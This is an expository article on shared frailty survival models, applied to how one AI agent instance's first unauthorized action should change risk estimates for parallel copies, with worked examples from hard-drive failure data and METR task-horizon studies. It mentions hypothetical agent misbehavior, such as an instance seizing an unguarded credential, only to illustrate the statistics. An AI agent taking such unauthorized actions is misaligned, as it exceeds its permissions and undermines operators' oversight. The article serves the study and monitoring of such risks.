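# Shared frailty survival models for time to first misbehavior across parallel AI instances

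## How a shared hidden factor links failure times

A shared frailty model is a statistical model of the time until an event, such as a death, an infection or a machine breakdown, among units that belong to groups. Each group has an unobserved factor, its frailty, which multiplies the event rate for every member. Demographers, biostatisticians and reliability engineers have developed such models since the late 1970s for relatives who share genes, patients who share a hospital and components that share a machine.

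Copies of one AI model form a similar kind of group. A company can run hundreds of them in parallel for hours or days, each on its own task, and occasionally a copy does something nobody authorized. If one does so on day three, what can an observer infer about the copies still running?

When one copy of an agent misbehaves, the cause may lie in its task alone, in which case the risk estimates for the other copies should not change. But if the cause is something all the copies share, such as their weights, a badly worded instruction, or overly broad permissions, the others are riskier than they seemed, even though the copies have not communicated. The observer usually does not know which kind of cause it was. A shared frailty model can be used to calculate how much one copy's misbehavior should change the risk estimate for the rest. Nobody appears to have published a fit of the model to misbehavior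 by AI agents, so the case for using it rests on its record in other fields and on whether its assumptions suit agents.

### Instances, incidents and censoring

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and context. The *incident* is the event whose time matters, normally the instance's first unauthorized action. Whoever collects the data must decide beforehand what counts as unauthorized, because reading a forbidden file and deleting one can happen days apart in the same instance. A *group* is a set of instances that, by assumption, share a frailty, for example all instances of one model version. The records might look like this invented set:

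| Instance | Group | Days observed | Actions taken | Incident? | Why observation ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Version A | 3 | 300 | Yes | Incident |
| A2 | Version A | 11 | 1,100 | Yes | Incident |
| A3 | Version A | 100 | 10,000 | No | Study ended |
| B1 | Version B | 40 | 16,000 | No | Task finished |
| B2 | Version B | 62 | 24,800 | Yes | Incident |
| B3 | Version B | 100 | 40,000 | No | Study ended |

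Half of these instances had no incident during observation. Statisticians call such records *censored*. For B1, we know only that any incident would have come after day 40. Leaving B1 out would discard 40 days of good behavior, and entering 40 as its failure time would record an incident that was not observed. The standard solution is to record the earlier of the event time and the censoring time for each unit, with a flag for which came first. *Laplacian-P-splines for shared Gamma frailty models* (Lewczuk, Gressani and colleagues, 2026) sets this out in its model section. *Parametric frailty and shared frailty survival models* (Gutierrez, 2002) prints medical data in this form. Each of 38 kidney patients has two times from catheter insertion to infection, and the flag is zero when the catheter was removed for another reason.

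At any moment, the *risk set* consists of the instances still under observation that have not yet had their incident. On day 50 it contains A3, B2 and B3.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

The *hazard*, h(t), is the rate at which incidents occur at time t among the instances in the risk set. More exactly, it is the probability that an instance with no earlier incident has one within a short interval after t, divided by the length of the interval, in the limit as the interval shrinks to zero. A hazard of 0.01 a day means that about 1% of the instances still at risk will have their incident within the next day.

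The *cumulative hazard*, H(t), is the hazard added up from the start to time t. At 0.01 a day for 100 days it comes to 1. It is not a probability, and over a longer run it would pass 1 without any contradiction. The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability of no incident by time t, and the two have a fixed relation:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of getting through many short intervals without an incident. If an instance has a 99% chance of getting through each day, its chance of getting through 100 days is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Dividing the days into ever shorter intervals, and the risk along with them, brings the product to exp(−1), which is also about 0.37. Survival here means only that an agent has not had an incident, so an instance that finishes its task and shuts down has not failed.

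### The choice of clock

Time for a patient is measured in days or months, but an analyst can measure an AI agent's time in at least three ways, by wall time, by the number of actions the agent has taken (commands run, files opened, messages sent), or by the number of tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. The choice changes the hazard, because the rate per day is the rate per action multiplied by the number of actions per day. An agent with a constant hazard of 0.0001 per action has a hazard of 0.01 per day if it takes 100 actions a day. If it spends a night waiting for a program to finish, its hazard per hour drops to zero and rises again in the morning, although nothing about the agent has changed.

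The choice of clock also affects how different two groups look. In the invented table, version A had two incidents in 114 instance-days and version B had one in 202, so A's rate per day is about three and a half times B's. But B's instances worked four times as fast, so A's rate per action is about fourteen times B's. Three incidents are far too few to conclude anything about either version. Wall time can also show a difference between versions that are equally risky per action. If one runs four times as fast, each of its instances has four times the hazard on wall time, and an analyst who had recorded only hours would attribute the difference to a hidden weakness.

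Survival analysis has a second family of models, accelerated failure time models, in which a factor stretches or compresses time. *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (Gorfine and Zucker, 2022) gives the version with a shared factor. In simplified notation, a group whose time runs c times as fast has the hazard c · h0(ct), where h0 is the hazard of an ordinary group. When h0 is constant, the c inside the brackets makes no difference, so faster time is indistinguishable from a higher frailty. The same holds when h0 is proportional to a power of time, as in the widely used Weibull model. If the hazard grows in proportion to t, for example, a group at double speed has four times the hazard throughout. With other shapes, the two can be distinguished. If an ordinary group's hazard peaks on day 20, the hazard of a group at double speed peaks on day ten, whereas a higher frailty would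 raise the peak but leave it on day 20.

For units that can have several events, *A tutorial on frailty models* (Balan and Putter, 2020) distinguishes calendar time, measured from the origin of the process, from gap time, measured from the previous event. On the calendar scale, earlier events do not affect the rate of later ones once the frailty is known. On the gap scale, the hazard restarts after each event. An operator who lets an agent keep running after its first incident has to choose between the two scales, unless only first incidents are being modeled.

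There seems to be no standard time scale for agents. A reasonable choice is the one that tracks opportunities for an incident: actions if incidents come from the agent's own decisions, tokens if they come from a growing context, and wall time if they come from outside. If a password leaks at noon on Tuesday, it leaks for every instance at once, however many actions each has taken, and an analyst who discarded the wall times would miss the coincidence. The examples below use days.

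### The model

The model has one line:

h(t | Z) = Z · h0(t)

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard, Z is the group's frailty, and the bar means "given". All instances in a group share the same Z, which varies between groups. A group with Z = 2 has incidents at twice the baseline rate throughout, and a group with Z = 0.5 has them at half the baseline rate. By convention Z averages 1 across groups, since otherwise one could double every frailty, halve the baseline and have the same model. The *frailty variance*, θ, is the variance of Z. If θ is zero, all groups are alike and no hidden factor links their members.

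Gutierrez notes that a frailty can be thought of as the combined effect of variables left out of the model. This is a natural interpretation for AI systems too. If the analyst knows that one version had internet access and another did not, that difference belongs in the model as a measured variable with its own multiplier on the baseline. Z then covers the remaining differences, such as unidentified quirks of training. A fleet with a large θ in a crude analysis can therefore have a small one in an analysis with better records.

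Write H from now on for the cumulative hazard of a unit whose frailty is 1. An instance in a group with frailty Z then gets through with probability exp(−ZH). An observer who does not know Z has to average this over all the values Z might take, and for that needs a distribution. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, whose density at z is proportional to

z^(1/θ − 1) · exp(−z/θ)

It takes only positive values, and in this form it has mean 1 and variance θ. It also makes the averaging easy. Multiplying the density by exp(−zH) leaves the power of z alone and changes the exponential to exp(−z(1/θ + H)), so the result has the shape of a gamma density again, with 1/θ + H where 1/θ used to be. The area under such a curve is proportional to that quantity raised to the power −1/θ. Dividing the new area by the old one gives the *marginal survival*, the survival of an instance picked from a group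 of unknown frailty:

S(t) = (1 + θH)^(−1/θ)

As θ shrinks towards zero this turns back into exp(−H).

With a baseline hazard of 0.01 a day, 100 days, and θ = 1, H is 1, and one instance gets through with probability 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, against 0.37 with no frailty. A θ of 1 means the hazard varies a lot between groups. About one group in ten has a hazard below a tenth of the average, and one in twenty has more than three times the average. Survival is higher than 0.37 because the safe groups gain more survivors than the dangerous groups lose. A group at three times the baseline can lose at most the 37% of its instances that would have survived at the baseline hazard, while a very safe group keeps nearly all of its instances. For the same reason, the *marginal hazard*, the hazard an observer sees in the mixed population, falls over time even when every group's own hazard is flat.

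### Two members of one group

The model assumes that once Z is known, the members of a group are independent. Two instances with cumulative hazards H1 and H2 then both get through with probability exp(−ZH1) · exp(−ZH2), which is exp(−Z(H1 + H2)). This has the same form as before with H1 + H2 in place of H, so the same averaging gives the *joint survival*:

S(t1, t2) = (1 + θ(H1 + H2))^(−1/θ)

In the example both survive the 100 days with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. Two unrelated instances with the same marginal survival of 0.50 would both survive with probability 0.25. (Squaring the 0.37 would be the wrong comparison, since it would mix the effect of sharing a frailty with the effect of having one.)

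Under the shared frailty, the probabilities of no incidents, exactly one and two are one third each. Under independence, they are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The expected number of incidents is 1 in both cases, but the shared frailty makes both extremes more likely. An operator who plans for the average will therefore see no incidents more often, and also see both instances misbehave more often, than under independence.

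### One incident on day three

Balan and Putter give the formula that answers the opening question. Let N be the number of incidents in the group so far, and let H_total be the sum of the cumulative hazards of all its members, each counted up to its incident or to the present. With a gamma frailty, the expected value of Z given this record is

E[Z | record] = (1 + θN) / (1 + θH_total)

The numerator grows with the number of incidents observed, and the denominator grows with the number expected over the same exposure if the group were average.

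In a group of two, with the hazard still at 0.01 a day and θ = 1, each instance has accumulated a hazard of 0.03 by day three, so H_total is 0.06. The expected frailty is then 1/1.06 (about 0.94) if neither instance has had an incident, and 2/1.06 (about 1.89) if one has just had one. That incident raises the other instance's estimated hazard from 0.0094 to 0.019 a day and lowers its chance of reaching day 100 without an incident from 0.52 to 0.27.

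With 100 instances, H_total is 3, so an average group would have had about three incidents by now. After the same single incident, the expected frailty is 2/4, or 0.5, and the group looks safer than average. Without the incident, the expected frailty would have been 0.25. The first incident in a large group is therefore bad news, because it raises the estimate, but the operator may be wrong to conclude from it that the model version is bad. The larger group also gives a more precise estimate. Given the record, the standard deviation of the frailty is about 0.35, compared with 1.33 for the pair.

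These figures take θ and the baseline hazard as known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from many groups, and a fleet of a single model version is only one group, whatever its size.

### Cross-ratio and Kendall's tau

In both groups the incident doubled the estimate. That is no accident of the numbers. The *cross-ratio* compares the hazard of one member, given that another member had its incident at time t1, with the hazard it would have if the other had got past t1 without one. The denominators in the formula above are the same in the two cases and cancel, which leaves

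cross-ratio = 1 + θ

One incident therefore doubles the hazard of each remaining member at θ = 1 and raises it by half at θ = 0.5. The cross-ratio is a local measure, describing one member's rate at one moment, and for most frailty distributions it varies with time. Lewczuk and colleagues note that the gamma is the only continuous frailty distribution for which it stays constant.

The constant ratio compares against a case where the partner was last seen in good order at t1. An operator on day 100 would more naturally compare against a pair in which neither instance has had an incident by then, and Balan and Putter describe an adjusted cross-ratio for that purpose. In the running example, with an incident on day three, the adjusted ratio is 2 on day three and almost 3 on day 100. It rises because a pair with no incident in 100 days has a very good record, so the pair with the incident looks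 worse by comparison.

*Kendall's tau* summarizes the dependence over the whole period in one number. Take two groups with two instances each. Check which group's first instance lasted longer, then which group's second instance lasted longer. If the answers agree, the pairs are concordant. Tau is the probability of agreement minus the probability of disagreement, and for the gamma model it is

tau = θ / (θ + 2)

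*Pooled incidence and predictors of infant mortality in low- and middle-income countries* uses this formula to express how strongly the survival times of infants in the same cluster are associated. When θ = 1, tau is one third, so the two comparisons agree two times out of three.

The ordinary correlation coefficient does not exist in the running example because, with a constant baseline hazard and θ = 1, a few groups are so safe that the average time to an incident is infinite. Tau can still be used because it depends only on the order of the times. For the same reason, it does not change if the analyst replaces days with another clock, provided that the new clock runs at the same pace for every instance. Even where the ordinary correlation exists, it can mislead. Balan and Putter derive a formula for it when pairs with exponential times share a normally distributed risk variable. Under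 that formula, the correlation never exceeds one half, however much the pairs differ, because each member's time still varies by chance even when the group's risk is fully known.

The table collects the quantities for a cumulative hazard of 1 per instance.

| θ | Cross-ratio | Kendall's tau | One survives | Both survive | Both survive if independent, same marginal survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
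| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

### Where the model comes from

The shared frailty model came from epidemiology. Clayton (1978), in *Model for association in bivariate life tables and its application in epidemiological-studies*, proposed a model for the association between two survival times to analyze how chronic diseases run in families. The word "frailty" came a year later from demography. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, built life tables for populations whose members differ in their endowment for longevity. They gave each individual a separate frailty and found that standard methods, which ignore such differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. Lewczuk and colleagues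 trace individual frailty back to earlier work by Beard, and credit Holt and Prentice alongside Clayton for shared frailty.

Engineers reached the same structure by studying how the components of a system fail. In 1986, Lindley and Singpurwalla argued in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system* that components share an environment, so a harsh one makes them all fail early. They were objecting to the usual assumption that components fail independently. A *Letter to the editor* about their model gives a simpler version, in which each component has its own lifetime and a single environmental factor, Z, divides every lifetime. When the component hazards are constant, dividing the lifetimes by Z is the same as multiplying the hazards by Z.

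Instances of one AI version share weights, much as relatives share genes, and instances in one deployment share an environment of instructions, tools and permissions. A single frailty term Z combines the two effects. To separate them, an analyst would need data on the same version in several deployments and on several versions in the same deployment.

### What the model assumes

The strongest assumption is that members are independent once Z is known. As Gorfine and Zucker put it, the frailty must capture all the dependence within the group, so one instance's incident may not cause another's. Agents that read each other's messages or work in the same files can break this assumption, and the resulting contagion would appear as a large θ in a fitted model. A common shock, meaning an outside event that raises many hazards at once, can inflate θ in the same way. The formula for updating Z does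 not account for why incidents clustered.

The model also assumes that Z stays constant over time. This is plausible if Z reflects a fixed set of weights, but less so if it reflects a deployment whose operators change the instructions partway through. *Multivariate life distributions induced by gamma process environments* (Singpurwalla and Youngren, 1989) instead lets the unknown common environment vary as a random process, and Balan and Putter list later models in which the frailty drifts, jumps or changes in steps. All of these alternatives require more data.

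Shared frailty models cannot represent negative dependence. Every member of a group has the same multiplier, so one member's incident can only raise the estimated risk for the others. But an incident could also lower their risk. If one instance seizes the only unguarded credential, the others can no longer take it, and if an incident leads the operator to tighten permissions, the remaining instances are safer than before. Correlated frailty models, in which members have separate but related frailties, can represent dependence of either sign.

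The reasons observation ends must also not depend on the frailty beyond what the record already contains. Halting every instance of a version after its first recorded incident does not bias the analysis, because the incident is in the data. But if an operator stops the instances whose transcripts look worrying and logs them as finished, this removes the likeliest failures and makes the version look less prone to misbehavior than it is. Late entry needs similar care. If monitoring begins on day ten, the instances then running are those that went nine unmonitored days without misbehaving. Balan and Putter warn that the frailties of such instances follow the distribution for survivors, which some software handles wrongly.

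Analysts choose the gamma distribution largely because its algebra is easy. Gorfine and Zucker caution that it imposes a restrictive form of dependence and encourage analysts to try others, though they also cite simulation studies in which the estimated effects of measured variables were robust when the true distribution was not gamma. The choice matters more for the dependence itself. Members' failures cluster mostly late in the observation period under a gamma frailty, but early under the positive stable distribution, which has much heavier tails. Under the positive stable distribution, one member's failure indicates high risk for the others at first and much lower risk later. If the weaknesses that AI instances share tend to appear in the first hours of a run, the constant doubling in the example would be too low at the start and too high by the end.

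## Hard drives of the same model

Estimating θ requires failure times from many groups, and data-center hard drives provide them. Since April 2013, the storage company Backblaze has published a daily file with one line for every drive in its fleet. Each line gives the drive's serial number, model, error counters and other readings, and a flag that marks a failure. Drives of one model share a design, and Backblaze has run about a hundred models, some with tens of thousands of drives.

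### Two estimates from the same fleet

Monaco, Gorfine and Hsu (2018), in *General Semiparametric Shared Frailty Model*, used about two years of these records to demonstrate frailtySurv, their R package. To make the drives more comparable, they kept only those made by Western Digital, which left 3,530 drives of 40 models and 178 failures. Each drive model formed a group, and groups ranged from 1 to 1,190 drives. They gave the frailty a gamma distribution and included four measured variables: temperature, and indicators for read errors, damaged sectors and sectors waiting to be remapped.

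The estimated θ was 1.5, with a standard error of 0.32. In the gamma model, this gives a cross-ratio of 2.5 and a Kendall's tau of 0.43, so a drive's hazard is 2.5 times as high once another drive of the same model has failed. Drives with sectors waiting to be remapped had about 11 times the hazard of other drives, while temperature had no detectable effect. The factor of 11 probably overstates how useful these sectors are as an early warning, because the analysis used each failed drive's last readings before failure.

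The second, much larger analysis, *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026, draft report), covers 504,624 drives of 99 models, with 2.0 million drive-years and 31,881 failures. A failure here means that Backblaze removed a drive because it had broken down or seemed likely to, so the event depends partly on the company's judgment. Drives already in service when the records begin count only from the age at which they first appear.

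Amer and Long estimated θ at 1.89 when they gave each drive model a frailty and included no information about the models. When they added the manufacturer, the capacity, the year of introduction and whether the drive contains helium, θ fell to 0.76, because the frailty no longer included those four differences. The Western Digital figure, which excludes differences between manufacturers but includes differences in capacity and age of design, lies between the two.

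The frailty term also mattered more than the shape of the hazard curve. Adding it improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by about 8,800. Replacing a constant hazard with a curve that falls in early life and rises with wear improved it by about 1,400.

### From failure times to frailties

Suppose for the moment that θ and the baseline hazard are known. In a group with frailty Z, a drive that fails at time t contributes Z · h0(t) · exp(−ZHj) to the likelihood, where Hj is that drive's own cumulative hazard. A censored drive contributes only exp(−ZHj). Let d be the number of failures in the group and let H, from here on, be the sum of the members' cumulative hazards. Multiplying the contributions together gives

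Z^d · exp(−ZH) · (product of h0 at the d failure times)

Averaging this over the gamma distribution, as before, gives the group's likelihood:

L = (product of h0 at the d failure times) · (1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)…(1 + (d − 1)θ) / (1 + θH)^(1/θ + d)

Wu, Feng and Li (2023), who compared six R packages for shared frailty models, give the same expression in logarithms. When a group has no failures, the expression reduces to the joint survival formula for two members, extended to any number of members. Each failure after the first adds a larger factor to the numerator than the one before, which is why a larger θ fits better when failures are concentrated in a few groups. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of L over all groups.

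The same algebra gives an estimate of each group's frailty. The gamma density multiplied by Z^d · exp(−ZH) is, apart from a constant, another gamma density, and its mean is

E[Z | record] = (1/θ + d) / (1/θ + H)

This is the update formula for one incident on day three, with top and bottom divided by θ. In this form, the starting assumption carries the same weight as having already seen 1/θ failures in the group where 1/θ were expected. At θ = 0.76 that is about 1.3 failures, which real data soon outweigh.

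In practice θ and the baseline hazard are unknown too, and the estimates of all three depend on one another. One solution is the expectation-maximization algorithm, which treats the frailties as missing data. The version Wu and colleagues describe starts with θ = 1 and a hazard fitted without frailty. It then computes every group's expected frailty, refits the hazard as if those values were known, re-estimates θ from them, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The frailtySurv package instead alternates between estimating the baseline hazard and the remaining parameters, and needed ten rounds for the Western Digital drives. Amer and Long gave their baseline hazard a fixed mathematical form, so they could maximize the likelihood directly.

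An invented example with two drive models illustrates the alternation. Model A has 3 failures in 300 drive-years, and model B has 9 in 100. Assuming a constant baseline hazard and fixing θ at 1 keeps the arithmetic short.

| Round | Baseline hazard per year | Frailty of A | Frailty of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.37 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| Last | 0.048 | 0.26 | 1.74 |

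The first baseline is 12 failures divided by 400 drive-years. At that rate A should have had 9 failures, so its frailty is (1 + 3)/(1 + 9), or 0.40. The second round divides the 12 failures by the drive-years weighted by frailty, 300 × 0.40 + 100 × 2.50, which gives 0.032. The first baseline was too low because the safer model supplied most of the drive-years. The rounds correct this, and at the end the two frailties average 1.

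Backblaze's fleet has a similar imbalance. Weighted by exposure, its drive models average only 0.76 times the frailty predicted from their manufacturer, capacity and other recorded features. Buying more of the models that work well would produce this pattern, though the records do not include Backblaze's reasons for its purchases.

### One drive model with 1,708 failures

The ST3000DM001, a three-terabyte Seagate drive, was the worst of the models with substantial exposure. Backblaze had 4,707 of them and recorded 1,708 failures. Amer and Long's fit predicts a hazard 2.86 times that of their reference drive from the drive model's recorded features. Taking the failures into account raises the estimate to 6.87 times.

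Working backward from these two figures gives an H of about 710. (This number and the arithmetic that follows are calculations from the published estimates.) H is the number of failures that would have been expected if the model had been typical for its features. With 1/θ = 1.32, the frailty relative to that prediction is

(1.32 + 1,708) / (1.32 + 710) = 2.40

and 2.40 × 2.86 brings back the published 6.87. The crude ratio of observed to expected failures is 2.41, so the starting assumption had almost no effect. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.06.

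A hypothetical model with a thousandth of the exposure has 2 failures where 0.71 were expected. Its crude ratio is higher, at 2.8, but its estimated frailty is only 3.32/2.03, or 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Two failures could easily be bad luck, so the formula pulls the estimate most of the way back towards 1.

### Good years and bad years

These calculations treat the 1,708 failures as evidence of one permanent trait. Amer and Long tested that assumption by comparing observed with expected failures for 601 combinations of drive model and calendar year. If drives failed independently after accounting for model and age, the squared difference between the two numbers would on average be about as large as the expected number. By their measure, it was 18.5 times as large. This much excess clustering would arise if a random factor with a standard deviation of 0.49 multiplied each model's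 hazard every year. Adjusting for years that were good or bad for the whole fleet lowered the standard deviation only to 0.46, so most of the variation was specific to particular drive models.

Amer and Long therefore extended the hazard to

h = Q · U · Z · h0

where Q is a factor for the calendar year that all drives share, U is a factor for one drive model in one year, and Z is the model's constant frailty. U averages 1. Its standard deviation is 0.97 for a model expected to have one failure in the year, 0.41 for a hundred expected failures and 0.27 for a thousand.

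Drives of one model now share the risk U · Z, which changes from year to year because of U. This breaks the assumption of a constant Z, so evidence goes out of date. Leaving Q aside, the estimates imply that, for a model with a hundred expected failures a year, an early failure raises the expected hazard of another drive of that model by about 85% if both run in the same year. The increase is about 58% if they run in different years, because the two drives then share only Z. The ordinary formula gives a failure from five years ago the same weight as one from last week.

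Beyond some point, a longer record also stops making forecasts more certain. If this model's average hazard were known exactly, its yearly failures would have a standard deviation of 10 under a constant frailty and about 43 with U. No amount of earlier data would reduce the 43.

Forecasts support this. Amer and Long predicted each drive model's failures in each of nine successive years, using earlier records and the actual number of drive-years in the forecast year. On the 169 model-years with the most history, 95% intervals from a statistical model without Q or U contained only 44% of the actual counts, compared with 92% for one with both. U supplied most of the width the intervals needed. A version with U but without Q covered 94%, but it predicted 37% too many failures because it did not account for a long decline in the fleet's overall failure rate. Amer and Long had used the same nine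 years to develop their models, so the test is not fully independent, but this can't explain a gap as wide as that between 44% and 92%.

Assuming a constant frailty can also make a temporary rise in failures look like a permanent defect. Among drive models with at least 100 failures, the ST3000DM001 had 95 times the frailty of the best one in the simpler fit. The ratio fell to 32 in the extended fit, because that fit attributed part of the model's excess failures to the years in which it ran.

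The cause of a bad year is unclear. A batch of drives may have reached an age at which failures are more common, or Backblaze may have started to remove suspect drives sooner. The company tends to deploy a drive model over a year or two, so drives of the same model are close in age on any given date. This makes it hard to tell from the data whether wear or an event on a particular date caused the failures. The same problem would arise with AI instances that all started in the same week.

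The risk shared by drives of the same model changed over time, even though a drive's design does not change after purchase. A version's weights also stay the same after training, so fixed weights are weak grounds for assuming a fixed Z. An analyst with long records could give each version a separate factor for each week or month, but only if each period has enough incidents to estimate how much the factor varies.

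### Why more drives do not replace more models

The ST4000DM000 had the most failures of any drive model, 5,790, and the 95% interval for its hazard multiplier is very narrow, from 0.475 to 0.500. But these failures provide no information about how much drive models differ from one another, which is what θ measures.

Strictly speaking, a long record of one group determines only the product Z · h0, and data from other groups are needed to separate Z from the baseline. In a simulation with 120 drive models, Amer and Long found that their 95% intervals for a large model's cumulative hazard contained the true value 95% of the time. The intervals for its multiplier Z alone did so only 48% of the time, because Amer and Long calculated them as if the estimated baseline were exact.

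With a single group, θ = 0 is always a best estimate, whatever the data, if the fit can freely scale the baseline up or down. The group's likelihood is an average over possible values of Z, so it cannot exceed the likelihood at the best single value, and the fit can match that likelihood with θ = 0 by rescaling the baseline. An analyst who fits the model to the instances of one AI version and gets θ = 0 has therefore learned nothing about whether those instances share a weakness.

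Wu and colleagues measured how the estimate improves with more groups. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several designs, with a true θ of 0.5, and fitted them with all six packages. The table gives the results for the most widely used package, survival, when 20% of the records were censored.

| Groups | Members per group | Average estimate of θ | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
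| 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Quadrupling the number of members in each group did not reduce the estimate's standard deviation, but spreading the same 400 members over 40 groups cut it by more than half.

The evidence on bias is mixed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the packages generally underestimate θ, and more so with few groups. The averages in the table support the first claim in two of the three designs, but they do not support the second, since ten groups of 40 gave an average above the true value. Bias also remained with 40 groups. The spread of the estimates and the confidence intervals for θ are stronger arguments for using many groups. The intervals contained the true value less often with ten groups than with 40.

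Estimates of θ are also skewed, so a symmetric interval fits poorly. Wu and colleagues recommend computing the interval on the logarithmic scale. For the Western Digital drives, this gives a range of about 0.98 to 2.3, compared with 0.87 to 2.1 for the usual symmetric interval. Even with data from 40 drive models, one failure might double the hazard for other drives of the same model or more than triple it.

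Heavy censoring makes the problem worse, and we should expect it if most AI instances never have an incident. With ten groups of ten and 80% of the records censored, two of the six packages failed to reach a solution for at least a third of the data sets.

### A developer's few versions

An AI developer may have five or ten versions with enough recorded running time to use. If the simulations are a guide, an estimate from ten versions with a true θ of 0.5 would typically be off by 0.3 or 0.4, which is too imprecise to distinguish a moderate shared risk from a negligible one.

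The versions are also unlikely to be independent draws. Successive versions may start from the same pretrained model or reuse much of the same training data, so a weakness in one can pass to the next. If the frailties of any two versions have a correlation of 0.6, the variance among them will average only 40% of θ, or 0.2 if θ is 0.5, because the baseline absorbs whatever the versions have in common. This smaller variance may be right for the next version in the same line, but it would be too low for a model trained from scratch, and an operator who relied on it would react too slowly to the first incidents.

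Amer and Long dealt with related drive models by including the manufacturer and other features as measured variables, and a developer could do the same with AI model families. But each variable uses up information about differences between groups. Monaco and colleagues note that their method needs far more groups than variables, so a developer with six versions could include hardly any.

Even data from 99 drive models did not make failures in new models predictable. Over the nine test years, 47 drive models entered service for the first time. The simpler fit predicted 769 failures among them in their first calendar year, but 126 occurred. Most of the error came from two large Seagate models in 2020, for which it predicted 587 failures and 43 occurred. The prediction intervals were still suitably wide, containing 94% of the individual counts.

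Developers could get more groups by pooling their records, provided they agreed on what counts as an incident. They could also treat each deployment as a group, although θ would then mix differences between deployments with differences between versions. If they do neither, they have to assume a value for θ rather than estimate it, so it makes sense to repeat any calculation with several values, such as 0.2, 1 and 2, and see whether the decision changes.

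## Why agents' failure rates seem to fall as tasks get longer

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has published a widely used record of how often AI agents fail at tasks of different lengths. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. They rated each task by how long skilled people took to complete it, from one second to 30 hours, and scored each run as a success or a failure.

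These data record task failures rather than misbehavior. An agent that cannot find a bug has failed without doing anything unauthorized. The data are useful because several people have analyzed them with survival models and disagreed about whether the hazard falls over time. Anyone who counts incidents of misbehavior will face the same question.

Time in these data means how long a task takes a human, so an agent that finishes a one-hour task in four minutes counts as having survived an hour. The data don't record when a run failed. A failed run at a one-hour task shows only that the agent went wrong somewhere in it, and a successful one only that the agent lasted at least the full hour. Statisticians call such records current status data. An analyst draws a survival curve from them by taking the success rate on one-hour tasks as S(1 hour) and the success rate on two-hour tasks as S(2 hours).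 Nobody has followed a run from its first hour into its second, so any change in the hazard comes from comparing different tasks.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest survival model, a constant hazard per minute of human task time. Each agent then has a half-life, equal to the task length at which it succeeds half the time (METR's 50% time horizon), and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

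The constant-hazard model fit people's results less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull model, in which

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

The hazard stays constant when the shape parameter k is 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February that k was below 1 for every model, with values clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The hazard drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles if k is 0.6, and by about a third if k is 0.37. Newer models had a lower λ, and so a lower hazard throughout, but about the same k.

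Ord gave up the constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since adding a parameter never makes the fit worse. But the agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted the same tasks. If a feature of the task collection pushes k below 1, it will do so for every model. Kwa and colleagues warn that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, since tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty.

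METR instead fits a log-logistic curve, which has two parameters, like the Weibull. In Hamilton's comparison it fit only slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves agree in the middle of the range, where most of the information is, and diverge at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. He considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing the data, but says the data do not favor either curve. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot confidently measure horizons even at 95% reliability. A safety analyst studying incidents that occur in fewer than one run in a hundred is working in this range, where estimates depend more on the choice of curve than on the data.

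### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The failure-rate curve can fall even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant at 2 per hour of human task time on half the tasks and at 0.2 on the other half. The table shows the result at different task lengths.

| Task length (hours) | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Hard tasks' share of successes | Marginal hazard per hour |
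|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 90% | 29% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 14% | 82% | 14% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2% | 67% | 3% | 0.25 |

At the start, the marginal hazard is the simple average of 2 and 0.2. By two hours, almost every attempt at a hard task has failed, so nearly all the attempts still at risk are on easy tasks and the marginal hazard is close to 0.2. An analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

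Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, writing that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time and that averaging over them would produce a declining hazard even if each task had a constant hazard. The refit shows that the hazard declines for the whole collection of tasks but does not rule out this explanation, so its finding is weaker than the title of Ord's revision suggests.

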